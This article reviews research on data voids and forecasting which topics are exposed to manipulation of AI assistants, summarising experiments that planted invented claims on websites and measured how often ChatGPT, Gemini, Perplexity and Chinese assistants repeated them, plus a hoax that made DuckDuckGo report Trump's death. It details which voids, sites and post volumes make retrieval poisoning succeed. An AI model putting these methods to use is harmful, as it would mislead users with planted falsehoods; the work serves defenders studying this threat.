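# Forecasting which topics are most exposed to manipulation of AI knowledge

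## What a data void is and why AI assistants are affected

An AI assistant is a chatbot or AI search product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity, that answers questions in prose, often after searching the web. Google also places AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results. All of these products build answers from text that other people have published, so somebody can change an answer by publishing something false. One false page should make little difference on a subject with thousands of reliable pages, but it may be the only page on a question that no reliable writer has covered. Researchers use the term "data void" for a question or search phrase on which little or no reliable material exists.

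If manipulation works mainly in data voids, defenders could in principle list the topics at risk before anyone attacks them. Whether they can in practice depends first on how published text gets into an AI assistant's answer.

### Training and retrieval

A language model learns its general knowledge from an enormous body of text, much of it from public web pages, up to a date called the knowledge cutoff. Planting false documents in that text is called training-data poisoning. A planted document competes with everything else the model learns from, and it has no effect until a new model is trained on it. False pages can affect answers sooner through retrieval, in which the assistant searches for pages when the user asks a question and answers from them. Google tells website owners that the models behind its AI search features use public pages both to learn patterns and to support particular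 answers.

Retrieval is the more immediate concern for data voids. An obscure or brand-new name is unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data, so the assistant tends to search the web for it, as Guerra, Jobe and colleagues point out in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026).

Google tells software developers that Gemini first determines whether a search would improve the answer and, if so, rewrites the question as one or more search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for news of cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then search for "CHS-114 conference 2025", which includes a name the researcher never typed. Google calls sending several related queries at once "query fan-out". For example, a question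 about a weedy lawn may produce one search for herbicides and another for ways to control weeds without chemicals.

*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) measured how assistants turn questions into searches. ChatGPT splits a question into about four keyword queries and keeps 43% of its words, while Gemini writes about three sub-questions that stay closer to the original. Both write new queries every time. Between two runs on the same day, ChatGPT's queries overlapped by only 2.7%, and the pages it cited by 15%. This variation makes it harder to measure exposure, which is how likely planted content on a topic is to reach users through AI answers. Planted content is any page or post that someone publishes to change what AI assistants say. Testers have to ask a question many times, because a single answer without planted content proves very little.

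A search system then returns candidate pages for each query. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a program called a reranker then scores those pages for relevance and credibility. Google's first page mostly doesn't show what an assistant will read, even though Google says that the AI features in its search engine rest on the same core ranking as ordinary Google Search. *What Drives AI Citations?* reports that only 5.6% of the pages Gemini cites are in Google's top ten, even for the queries Gemini itself wrote, although Gemini searches through Google. About half of ChatGPT's pages came from websites that appear in Google's top 50, so the assistants often take different pages from the same sites.

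AI products also draw on different sites than ordinary search does. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), which compared ordinary Google results with Gemini and Google's AI summaries, found the AI products significantly less likely to use popular websites or educational and government institutions. On consumer questions, *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI products covering niche items leaned on a small, shared set of review sites and discussion threads. A defender who checks a topic on Google's first page is therefore largely looking at the wrong pages.

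Last, the assistant selects passages and writes a single answer. Pages drop out here too, since an assistant can read a page without citing it, or cite it while using almost none of its content. Guerra and colleagues count a page as *cited* when the response includes both its content and a link to it, *used* when it includes only the content, *listed* when it includes only the link, and *absent* when it includes neither.

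None of this machinery adds knowledge that nobody has published. A reranker can rank a health agency's page above a supplement seller's page only if the agency has written one.

### Where the idea came from, and the five kinds

People exploited searches that had no results long before AI assistants existed. In 2004 a company called DarkBlue held a contest to rank first on Google for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that until then appeared nowhere on the web. The blogger Anil Dash beat professional search optimizers with one post on an established site that many others linked to. According to Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), that post still ranked first fifteen years later.

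Michael Golebiewski of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, coined the term "data void". In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, the researcher danah boyd recalls that in 2016 the two of them noticed conspiracy theorists, supplement salesmen and hate groups building up material around phrases that few people used. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, defined the problem as search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Search terms range from "basketball", which has plenty of relevant data, to random strings of letters, which have little or none, with a long tail in between. Their plainest example from that tail is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Searching for it mostly returned the weather, property and directory pages that some websites generate for every American town. Bing's records for February 2018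 held so few searches for the name that Golebiewski and boyd suspected they had made all of them.

The 2018 paper listed three kinds of void. In their revision of October 2019 Golebiewski and boyd described five.

Breaking news creates a data void when people start searching for a name before reporters have written about it. Hardly anyone had looked up Sutherland Springs, Texas, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. In the first hours, far-right users spread the claim that the gunman belonged to Antifa, a left-wing movement, and it reached the first page of search results because there was little else to show.

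A strategic new term is a phrase that manipulators invent and surround with their own material before the wider public hears it. Golebiewski and boyd (2019) trace "crisis actors" to conspiracy forums, where members used it to suggest that survivors and parents from the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting were performers. Six years later, after another school shooting, the phrase reached national television. Viewers who looked it up found years of conspiracy material and very little to contradict it.

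Writers stop using outdated terms before people stop searching for them. *The Fragmentation of Truth* (boyd, 2019) uses the word "Negro" as an example. Google returned explanations that the word is dated and offensive, but YouTube returned mostly archive footage without context.

Fragmented concepts arise when two phrasings of one subject lead to separate bodies of material. In the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned different pages with different political leanings.

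Problematic queries are questions so loaded that well-informed people rarely think to answer them. When boyd searched YouTube for "Did the Holocaust happen?", the first result came from a Holocaust denier.

Golebiewski and boyd thought that search companies could deal with problematic queries and outdated terms much more easily than with strategic terms or breaking news. Forecasters face a similar divide. The wording of an outdated, fragmented or problematic query already exists, so a defender can test it on an assistant today. Nobody can test a phrase that a manipulator has yet to invent, or the name of the next small town to suffer a shooting, so the best available forecast in those cases is about a class of questions. Guerra and colleagues have since tested all five kinds of data void on AI assistants, using claims they invented.

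### Why a void belongs to a question

Even a heavily reported subject, such as the war in Ukraine, can contain questions that nobody has answered, so subjects don't divide neatly into well covered and badly covered. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. When asked about the massacre in Bucha, every leading chatbot except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. Yet several chatbots repeated a story that a Russian strike had killed a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen. Russian state media had made Hansen up, and other reporters had not covered him. The Danish military denied having any such instructor.

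Guerra and colleagues created the same situation on purpose. They invented a hair tool at CES that cured headaches and planted a page about it. CES is a large technology fair with heavy press coverage, but no other page mentioned the tool, and assistants cited the planted page in eight of nine answers. False claims about famous subjects can create data voids because nobody publishes a denial before the claim is made. Prior coverage, the amount of reliable material that exists before anyone plants anything, therefore has to mean coverage of the specific question rather than the subject.

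The wording of a search also affects what it returns. In 2018 Golebiewski and boyd wrote that almost nobody outside white supremacist circles made websites using the phrase "black on white crime". Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that searching for those words had changed him. Press coverage of the murders then gave search engines better material for the phrase, and white nationalists moved on to a different one. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi argues, in a talk published as Tripodi and Moeller's *Data Voids and Echo Chambers* (2025), that people's view of the world shapes the search terms they choose.

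AI assistants could close some of these gaps because they rewrite the question. Google says its systems can connect a question to pages that use different words. This should help most with fragmented concepts, where good material exists under another name. It can do little for an invented product or person, which has no other name to find. Rewriting is also unreliable. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found AI search less robust than ordinary search to small changes in a query.

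### What a written answer hides

A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of about ten pages, each with a snippet (*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, 2025). Someone who looks down that list can notice when it consists of blogs and fringe forums, with no reputable source. On some searches, Google also adds a banner warning that the results are poor or changing quickly. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines these banners.

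Most of those cues disappear when an assistant turns the pages into a paragraph. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a parent who asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. The seller chose the name because nothing else used it, so the few pages the assistant finds are all the seller's. The parent sees a fluent answer with a handful of citations, and nothing in it shows that they all come from one person. Outsiders see even less than the parent does. Sadeghi notes that people can flag and count false posts on social media, whereas a chatbot's answer appears in a private conversation.

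Lists of search results gave users little protection, however. On Bing, users went to a second page of results for fewer than 3% of queries. Google shortened a Newsweek headline about Sutherland Springs to "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders", cutting the words that attributed the claim to far-right media. Roof, too, saw a list of results. AI assistants even have the advantage that they can tell users there is not enough information, which, as boyd recalls, search engines never did in those years. Guerra and colleagues relied on this when they prepared their experiment. For most of their invented claims, they accepted the claim as a void if ChatGPT searched the web and reported finding little or nothing. It is still an open question how often an assistant would give that reply after someone had planted a single page.

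### Three questions in one forecast

Harrold-Oklaunion was a nearly perfect void, and as far as anyone knows it did no harm, because nobody had a reason to lie about the place and nobody was searching for it. A forecast of exposure therefore has to answer three questions. If someone planted content on this topic, would AI assistants use it? Would anyone plant it? And would people ask? As a rough calculation:

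expected number of affected answers = (probability that someone plants content) × (probability that an answer uses it, once planted) × (number of times people ask)

An example with made-up figures illustrates why all three terms matter. Assistants might repeat planted content about an obscure village 80% of the time, but if the chance that anyone plants it is 1% and people ask 50 questions a year, the expected harm is 0.4 manipulated answers a year. For a contested medical rumour, assistants might repeat planted content only 10% of the time, but with a 50% chance of an attempt and 100,000 questions a year, the expected harm is 5,000 manipulated answers, even though a ranking by emptiness alone would put the village first.

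Each term needs different evidence. Experiments with harmless planted pages can measure how readily assistants use them. Forecasters have to estimate the likelihood of an attempt from past campaigns and from who would gain, and demand from search data. The terms also affect one another. Manipulators prefer topics that people will ask about, and they can create demand by urging an audience to look up a phrase, which Guerra and colleagues call priming. Their experiment left out priming and assumed that the user was already asking, so their success rates measure only whether assistants use planted content.

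They report the influences on that probability as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If planted content appears in 20 of 100 answers, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another, so a rise from 20 answers in 100 to 50 in 100 gives an odds ratio of 4, even though the share of answers is only 2.5 times as large. A 95% confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval around an odds ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with the condition making no difference.

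## Fifty-six invented claims planted on the web

Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi measured how often AI assistants use planted content once it is published. They invented 56 harmless claims, published one web page about each, and asked three assistants about them. They say theirs is the first controlled experiment of this kind. Researchers who study real influence campaigns usually can't tell what an assistant would have answered without the false pages. This experiment avoids that problem because the claims did not exist until the researchers invented them.

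### Making the voids

Two of the researchers drafted 90 claims, covering the five kinds of data void and five subject areas (business, health, law, politics and technology). Each claim included three to five markers, which are invented phrases or figures that appear nowhere else. An answer that repeats a marker almost certainly drew on the planted page.

The breaking-news claims attached a false detail to a real event. One was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red, and its markers included an "AeroColor Safety Study 2025" and a Professor Benji Nato. The strategic new terms included "algorithmic sanctuary zones", supposedly places without sensors or tracking. "Heart balm actions", an old name for lawsuits over emotional harm, took on a new meaning as emotional-security claims for pregnant women. The fragmented concepts included "pig-bucket expenditure" for pork-barrel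 spending. One problematic query was why governments were using 5G towers to move people into the countryside.

The other authors voted on the 90 drafts and rejected 34. They removed a medical regimen that could have hurt anyone who came across it, and conspiracy theories that resembled real ones about vaccines. They also removed claims that failed as voids, such as one built on "hysteria", an outdated term that people still use. As a final check before publishing, they asked ChatGPT the questions for 23 randomly chosen claims. It denied 17 of the claims and related the other six to something that exists.

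Twenty of the pages went on a website that was more than six years old and already had links from other sites. Another 21 went on new sites that Google knew about, and 15 went on new sites that nobody had announced to a search engine. Guerra and colleagues call these three groups high, medium and low visibility.

The assistants were ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, all with web search on. The researchers kept their questions short, reasoning that someone who has half heard a rumour won't repeat all of it. They asked each question in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone, which produced 504 answers across the 56 claims and three assistants.

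They first asked the questions ten days after publication, repeated them daily, and counted only the answers from day 25. By then, each assistant's outcome matched the previous day's for more than 80% of the claims. But only 66% to 77% of the claims, depending on the assistant, kept the same outcome throughout the last five days. The totals are therefore more reliable than the result for any one claim.

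### How often the claims got through

Guerra and colleagues counted an answer as a success for the attacker if it cited, used or listed the planted page. That happened in 156 of the assistants' 504 answers, or 31%. Among these, 144 cited the page, five used it without credit and seven only listed it.

No page on a low-visibility site ever appeared, probably because the assistants' searches never returned those pages. Excluding the 135 answers for those sites raises the success rate from 31% to 42.3%, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many claims the researchers put on each kind of site. On the established site alone, the rate was 56% (101 of 180 answers).

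The assistants look worse when the count is by claim instead of by answer. Of the 41 claims on high- and medium-visibility sites, 33 appeared in at least one of the nine answers for that claim, and each was supported by only one page.

An assistant that repeats a false claim can still protect the user by adding that it found only one unconfirmed source. The researchers looked for such warnings in the 149 answers that cited or used planted content. They counted any nearby caveat, even a remark that the page was not an official source. Only 40 answers, or 26.8%, had one. The other 109, about one in five of all 504 answers, gave the user invented content with no sign of doubt.

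Among answers that contained planted content, 18 of 44 included a warning when the question was skeptical, compared with 8 of 50 when it was neutral. Users who already had doubts therefore got more help than those who simply asked. Gemini gave a warning in one answer out of 18 when the question was neutral.

The odds of a warning also varied with the kind of void. Breaking-news claims had about twice the average odds, and outdated terms had about a third of the average. An old word revived with a new meaning may therefore get fewer mentions than a lie attached to a news event, but the assistants are more likely to repeat the new meaning without a warning.

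### What predicted success

To separate the influences, Guerra and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of success while holding the others constant. It adds up contributions on a logarithmic scale:

log(odds of success) = baseline + kind of void + site visibility + assistant + tone + subject area + page style + individual claim

Breaking news, for example, has a coefficient of 1.27. Raising the constant *e* to that power gives the odds ratio, 3.57. Each odds ratio compares one kind of void with the average across all five kinds. The experiment had no well-covered topics, so it provides no odds ratio comparing a void with one.

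| Kind of void | Claims | Successes | Rate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 10 | 44 of 90 | 49% | 3.57 (1.55 to 8.25) |
| Strategic new terms | 11 | 33 of 99 | 33% | 1.19 (0.79 to 1.77) |
| Outdated terms | 12 | 31 of 108 | 29% | 1.10 (0.72 to 1.68) |
| Fragmented concepts | 12 | 29 of 108 | 27% | 0.74 (0.50 to 1.11) |
| Problematic queries | 11 | 19 of 99 | 19% | 0.29 (0.18 to 0.45) |

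Of the five kinds, only breaking news (odds ratio 3.57) and problematic queries (0.29) differ clearly from the average. The odds for breaking news are about twelve times those for problematic queries, but the raw counts give a ratio of only four. The regression figure is larger because it compares claims in otherwise identical circumstances, whereas averaging over very different sites and claims pulls odds ratios towards 1. A defender with a mixed batch of topics should expect a gap closer to the raw one.

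The intervals in the table are probably too narrow. Each claim belongs to only one kind of void, so each comparison depends on ten to twelve claims, however many answers they produced. Given how much the claims differed from one another, a rough calculation suggests that each odds ratio is uncertain by at least a factor of two in either direction. Only the breaking-news interval is that wide, and Guerra and colleagues caution that such estimates can depend on how one computes the uncertainty. Widening the interval for problematic queries to match gives about 0.14 to 0.60, which is still below the average. I would trust the order of the top and bottom kinds, but not the second digit of either odds ratio.

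Guerra and colleagues suggest that breaking-news claims benefit from being recent and tied to a real event, while loaded questions may trigger the assistants' safeguards, but they tested neither explanation. Their breaking-news events were mostly exhibitions, conferences and funding announcements, and the counted answers came 25 days after the pages went up. The experiment therefore measured how well false details about routine events last for a few weeks, which is a very different situation from the first hours after a shooting.

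#### The site mattered most

Visibility had the strongest effect in the regression, with odds ratios of 17.5 for high, 3.43 for medium and 0.02 for low. These ratios are less exact than they look. The low-visibility condition produced no successes, so the data alone cannot fix its odds ratio, because any smaller number would fit slightly better. The 0.02 therefore partly reflects assumptions in the fitting method. The other two ratios are affected too, because each compares its level with an average that includes the low one. The success rates are safer to rely on, at 56% on the established site and 29% on the new sites that Google knew about.

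Visibility also combines a site's age, its links, its host and whether search engines have indexed it, and this experiment cannot separate their effects. A more basic problem for forecasting is that visibility is a property of the attacker's website, not the topic. A defender ranking a hundred topics cannot judge visibility from the topics themselves, and can at most ask which ones interest people who already own established sites.

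#### Assistants and tone

Overall success rates were nearly the same for all three assistants, at 33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the others. Because the experiment might have been too small to detect a difference, Guerra and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects above a chosen size. It ruled out the possibility that any assistant's odds were more than double, or less than half, the average. They concluded that users could not reliably protect themselves by switching assistants.

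Splitting the same answers by site complicates that conclusion.

| Assistant | High visibility | Medium visibility | Low visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |

Gemini repeated claims from the established site twice as often as ChatGPT did, and claims from the new sites a third as often. Within each column the assistants faced the same claims, so the choice of claims doesn't explain the difference. The regression gives each assistant a single coefficient for all sites, so these opposite tendencies largely cancel out. The advice to users still holds, because they don't know what sort of site a false claim is on. But defenders who test a topic on only one assistant may badly misjudge how exposed it is on another.

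A skeptical tone gave users little protection. Success rates were 34% for excited questions, 31% for neutral ones and 28% for skeptical ones. The equivalence test again ruled out twofold differences from the average, but not smaller ones.

The wording of a question may matter more than its tone. In a side experiment, the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, as though the user had heard more of the story. The success rate rose from 31% to 39%. Asking the assistants to favour newer discussions gave a rate of 34%, with no change for ChatGPT. Testing a topic with one neutral question may therefore underestimate how often the manipulation succeeds when people use the rumour's own wording.

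#### Subject area

Subject area, such as health, politics or business, had no significant effect overall. Technology claims did somewhat worse than average, with an odds ratio of 0.60, but one modest difference among five areas is weak evidence. Ranking the 56 claims by how worrying their subject sounded would have predicted very little about how well they did, and the kind of void was a better predictor than the subject.

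### The difference between one claim and the next

Even the kind of void left a great deal unexplained. After accounting for all six factors, Guerra and colleagues found that nearly 37% of the remaining variation lay between individual claims. The figure comes from comparing two variances. The regression estimates that claims differ from one another with a variance of 1.899 on the logarithmic scale. Logistic regression assigns, by convention, a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, to the unpredictability of single answers. So:

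1.899 / (1.899 + 3.29) ≈ 0.37

This share would be close to zero if claims of the same kind, on the same kind of site, were interchangeable, and close to one if each claim either always worked or never worked.

The variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.38, and *e* to the power 1.38 is about 4. A claim one standard deviation above the average has about four times the odds of an average claim in identical circumstances, and a claim one standard deviation below has about a quarter. That fourfold difference is slightly larger than the advantage of breaking news. Knowing the kind of void helps a forecaster, but the differences within a kind are as large as the differences between kinds.

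Results varied widely between individual claims. Of two breaking-news claims on medium-visibility sites, one about a fictional startup at Singapore's 2026 budget appeared in eight of nine answers, while one about a fictional fungus-based plastic at a renewable-energy meeting appeared in one of nine. Among the problematic queries on the established site, a story about companies setting marketing budgets by "team-excitement ratings" succeeded eight times out of nine, while one about 5G towers and the countryside never succeeded.

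Prior coverage is an obvious candidate for the missing factor. Journalists and health agencies had been rebutting 5G conspiracies for years, whereas few people have probably ever written about team-excitement ratings. A claim about infrared transfer between phones, an outdated technology with plenty of real documentation, also failed in all nine answers despite being on the established site. But it is easy to find a pattern in hand-picked cases after seeing the results. Much has also been written about the political "smoke-filled room", yet a claim that recast it as policymaking by emoji succeeded in eight of nine answers.

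Guerra and colleagues checked whether each claim qualified as a void but did not score how empty it was, and the voids were not equally empty. A fragmented concept qualified only if the assistant could find material on the original idea, so "pig-bucket expenditure" had to compete with everything written about pork-barrel spending. The researchers offer this competition as one reason fragmented concepts came out slightly below average. Scoring the existing coverage before the pages went up might have explained some of the 37%. Without such a score, the experiment cannot show whether emptiness is a matter of degree or a threshold that all 56 claims had already passed.

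### How far the results carry

The experiment shows that one page can be enough for an invented claim to succeed, on several assistants and in every kind of void. It provides much weaker evidence about why. To show that sparse coverage was the cause, the researchers would have needed to plant similar claims on well-covered questions and find that they failed. Guerra and colleagues leave that comparison to a future experiment and warn that it may raise further ethical concerns, particularly if it adds false material to a well-covered field such as vaccine efficacy. A fair comparison is also hard to design, because success varied so much between claims that results for two sets of topics could differ for reasons unrelated to coverage.

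They did include one probe of a heavily covered story, a nonsensical claim linking the Epstein files to a company selling acrylic nails. It appeared in one of nine answers. That result is consistent with coverage protecting a topic, but the claim about the fungus-based plastic did no better, even though its topic lacked such coverage.

*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) offers a looser contrast. It describes a test in which the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots about false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked them and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. These falsehoods were already prominent enough for journalists to know about, so the data-void account would predict this result. But the questions and claims both differ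 from those in the Abu Dhabi experiment, so the gap between the two sets of results can't be used to estimate how much coverage helps.

The success rates probably understate what an organised campaign could achieve, because each claim appeared on only one page. Several pages on different sites could appear to confirm one another, and Guerra and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound for that reason. However, the questions made success more likely, since every one used the invented claim's key terms, whereas real users may ask in words that lead to other pages. I doubt that 31% is either a lower or an upper bound for anything outside the experiment.

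Using harmless claims could also make real topics look either more or less exposed than they are. The researchers kept only claims that were obviously made up, and an assistant might accept a plausible lie about a real company more readily than a story about emoji-only policymaking. But a dangerous medical claim might trigger safeguards that a claim about a fictional spice does not. I would be most reluctant to generalize from the low rate for problematic queries, because the researchers excluded the conspiracies that people actually ask about, which have both more committed promoters and more published rebuttals.

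The groups were uneven by design, with fewer pages on the sites where the researchers expected failure. The researchers also compared two page styles, with 46 claims in one and 10 in the other, and found no large effect. The regression can adjust for uneven groups, but its estimates for small groups are still less certain. At most two of the ten breaking-news claims were on low-visibility sites, compared with four of the twelve outdated terms. When those sites are excluded, breaking-news claims still succeeded in more than half of answers and problematic queries in about a quarter, so the ordering does not depend on this imbalance.

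The experiment tested ChatGPT running GPT-5.2. According to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT on 12 June 2026, four months before the paper appeared. Free users began moving to GPT-6 Luna in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Newer models may search better without warning more. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, as giving richer results from the web and fewer unnecessary caveats. A defender would want to know whether a caveat about a single unknown website counts as unnecessary.

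More recent evidence on warnings is indirect. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a November test in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky shopping sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. These rates can't update the 26.8%, because a fake shop differs from an invented fact. They suggest that newer assistants still often pass on bad sources without a warning, and that the choice of assistant can matter a good deal for some kinds of site.

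## Does existing coverage protect a topic?

Guerra and colleagues planted nearly all their claims in data voids. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, a study by Qi Liu and colleagues at Fudan University, also tested a well-covered topic. In April 2026, the team planted articles about an invented concept, an invented product and a question that people were already debating, then tracked how ten AI assistants used them. The assistants used the articles least on the debated question, as one would expect if prior coverage protects a topic. But they repeated the claims about the invented product almost as rarely, even though it had no prior coverage.

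### Measuring what assistants already know

The concept was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced cavitation (harmful bubbles) in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. The product was a split keyboard that supposedly cut wrist pressure by 62.3%. The debated question was whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The planted articles on it cited a made-up firm, Nexus Workforce Analytics, for the claim that AI tools already complete 91.3% of junior developers' tasks. These names and figures served as markers.

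Before publishing anything, the researchers checked what the assistants already knew, using a measure they call prior knowledge density:

prior knowledge density = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

N is the number of assistants, here ten. S is 1 for an assistant whose answer contains at least one factual claim specific to the topic, and 0 otherwise. If three of the ten had made a specific claim about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, its density would have been 0.3. The researchers required a density below 0.05. With ten assistants, density rises in steps of 0.1, so a topic passed only if none of them made a specific claim about it.

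The question about programmers would almost certainly have failed that test. For this topic, the researchers instead applied the formula to the markers, setting S to 1 if an answer already contained any of the invented names or figures. No answer did, so all three topics started with a score of zero, even though one of them was part of a busy public debate. The score supports the inference that a marker in a later answer came from the planted articles, but it does not measure how much coverage a topic had. Liu and colleagues did not compare topics with different densities of coverage.

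The measure is too crude to rank topics as it stands, though it is appealing because it takes only a few questions and no knowledge of the subject. An assistant that makes up an answer raises the density as much as one that finds a reliable page, and a topic with two reliable pages can score the same as one with two thousand.

### What happened to the three topics

The researchers published 27 articles, one about each topic on each of nine websites. Every day for a week, they asked the ten assistants five questions per topic. Of the 1,004 answers they collected, 176 (17.5%) cited a planted article and 75 (7.5%) contained a marker.

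Those percentages include the days before an assistant had found any of the articles. The researchers also calculated rates for each assistant starting on the day it first cited an article on the topic, to separate how slowly it found the articles from how often it then used them.

| Topic | Assistants that cited it | Answers with a citation | Answers with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% (129 of 205) | 32.2% (66 of 205) |
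| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% (31 of 85) | 4.7% (4 of 85) |
| Debated question | 3 of 10 | 18.8% (16 of 85) | 3.5% (3 of 85) |

These rates leave out assistants that never cited the planted article on a topic, which makes the product and the debated question look more exposed than they were. As a rough correction, if the 1,004 answers were divided evenly among the topics, planted articles were cited in about 39% of all answers on the concept, 9% on the product and 5% on the debated question. That makes the concept about eight times as exposed as the debated question, compared with about three times by the rates in the table. These whole-week figures are more useful to a defender, because users are also safe when an assistant never finds the planted page.

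Not every assistant followed this order. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, cited articles on the other two topics from the first day but never cited the invented concept. DeepSeek cited nothing. A few of the more striking rates also depend on little data. Tencent's Yuanbao cited the concept in 100% of its answers after first citation, but there were only five such answers, all on one day.

### Citing a page and repeating its claims

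On all three topics, the assistants cited the planted articles more often than they repeated the invented details. Perplexity cited articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol in 13 of 35 answers and repeated no invented details in them. Qwen cited the keyboard articles in 20 of 35 answers and repeated an invented detail in one. An assistant may cite a page because it matches the question but take the substance of its answer from other pages, or it may use the page's general description and leave out the invented details.

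A link that nobody opens does little harm, so the marker rate is the better estimate of how many users would see a false claim. It can still overstate or understate the harm. Liu and colleagues counted markers without assessing whether the assistant had cast doubt on them, so some of the marked answers may have contained a warning. Planted articles might also push an assistant towards a gloomier verdict on programmers' jobs without the answer repeating the 91.3% figure. Manipulators of a public debate often want that kind of shift, and the 3.5% for the debated question would not include it.

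### Why coverage can't take all the credit

The keyboard did less well than the Cactus Gravity Protocol even though neither had existing coverage, so a lack of coverage is not enough to expose a topic. This may be because questions about choosing a keyboard bring up pages about real keyboards, whereas a search for the Cactus Gravity Protocol brings up no close competitors. If so, coverage of rival products protected the topic, even though the keyboard itself had none.

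The questions also differed. Questions about the concept began by asking what it was, which an assistant can hardly answer without using the planted article. The keyboard questions asked whether it suited a certain need, how it compared with others and whether to buy it. An assistant can give that advice without repeating a laboratory figure. Because topic, competition and the purpose of the questions changed together, the researchers write that they "do not isolate a single cause".

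Liu and colleagues tested ten more invented topics, which better show how much results vary when coverage is absent. They published three posts on each topic and collected 210 answers per topic over a week. Nine of the ten topics met the study's criterion for success, which was that at least one answer cited a post or contained a marker. That is a low bar, but the overall rates were also high. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. These rates were much closer together than in the first test, so the large gap there was not a fixed feature of these assistants.

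Citation rates for the ten topics ranged from zero for a scented storage box to 58.1% for a photography project. The researchers think assistants misread the name of the box and searched for something else. The three household goods (the box, a smart door latch and a toy) had the three lowest rates, averaging 15%, compared with 40% for the other seven topics, which included a bookstore, a television show and a theme park. This fits the idea that products face competition from real alternatives, but the evidence is weak because there were only three products and one apparently failed because of its name.

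### More posts, and posts that no longer exist

If prior coverage protects a topic by outnumbering planted content, publishing more false posts should weaken that protection. Liu and colleagues invented six pieces of futuristic equipment and published between one and 20 articles about each on a single website. One article produced 24 citations across the ten assistants, and 20 articles produced 128, about five times as many.

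| Articles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 24 | 61 | 65 | 80 | 98 | 128 |

Most of the gain in citations per article came with the second article. That may be an accident, since each column in the table covers a different invention and some names are easier to find than others. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles at any volume.

The choice of website seemed to matter more than the number of posts. The researchers wrote a pair of articles about each of five obscure travel destinations, and put one on a site that assistants often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site showed up first every time. Some of the other sites still had not shown up after dozens of posts. The site had also mattered most in the 56-claim experiment.

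Deleting planted articles did not immediately remove them from answers. The researchers deleted their 27 articles after eleven days and kept asking questions for four more. ByteDance's assistant Doubao kept citing the deleted articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol throughout those four days. Citations of the keyboard articles stopped on Qwen but appeared on Doubao and Yuanbao, probably because those assistants were using stored copies or outdated search indexes. On the debated question, the citations were gone by the first day after deletion. The availability of other material to replace the articles may have helped, but there had also been few citations to begin with. Four days is too short to tell how long deleted claims last, but the results suggest that defenders can't rely on removal alone and may also have to publish reliable material on the question.

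### A president who had not died

In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI summary reporting that President Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, even though few living people get more press coverage. Members of an online group that writes nonsense for AI models to absorb had invented the story, which also claimed that Vice President JD Vance, "aged 205", had infected Trump and then died of rabies himself. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the summary cited a false news article alongside an unrelated report from ABC News. DuckDuckGo corrected the result and said that its feature had been "deliberately tricked".

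How badly existing coverage failed here depends on what people asked. A screenshot of the summary shows the search "when did trump die of rabies". Only the hoaxers had written anything that answered this question, so it was a data void within a heavily covered subject, much like the invented Danish pilot in the war in Ukraine. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the summary also appeared when users asked whether the president was dead. That would be a worse failure, because every account of something Trump did after 7 June answers that question.

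However, such accounts contradict the story only by implication, because reporters don't normally write that a president is still alive. An assistant has to retrieve a recent report, detect that it conflicts with the story of the death, and choose which to rely on. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, partly blames the coordinated hoax, but also the AI's poor job of combining its sources. Dellinger also notes that DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models, including small ones such as GPT-5.4 nano. A stronger model might have detected the contradiction.

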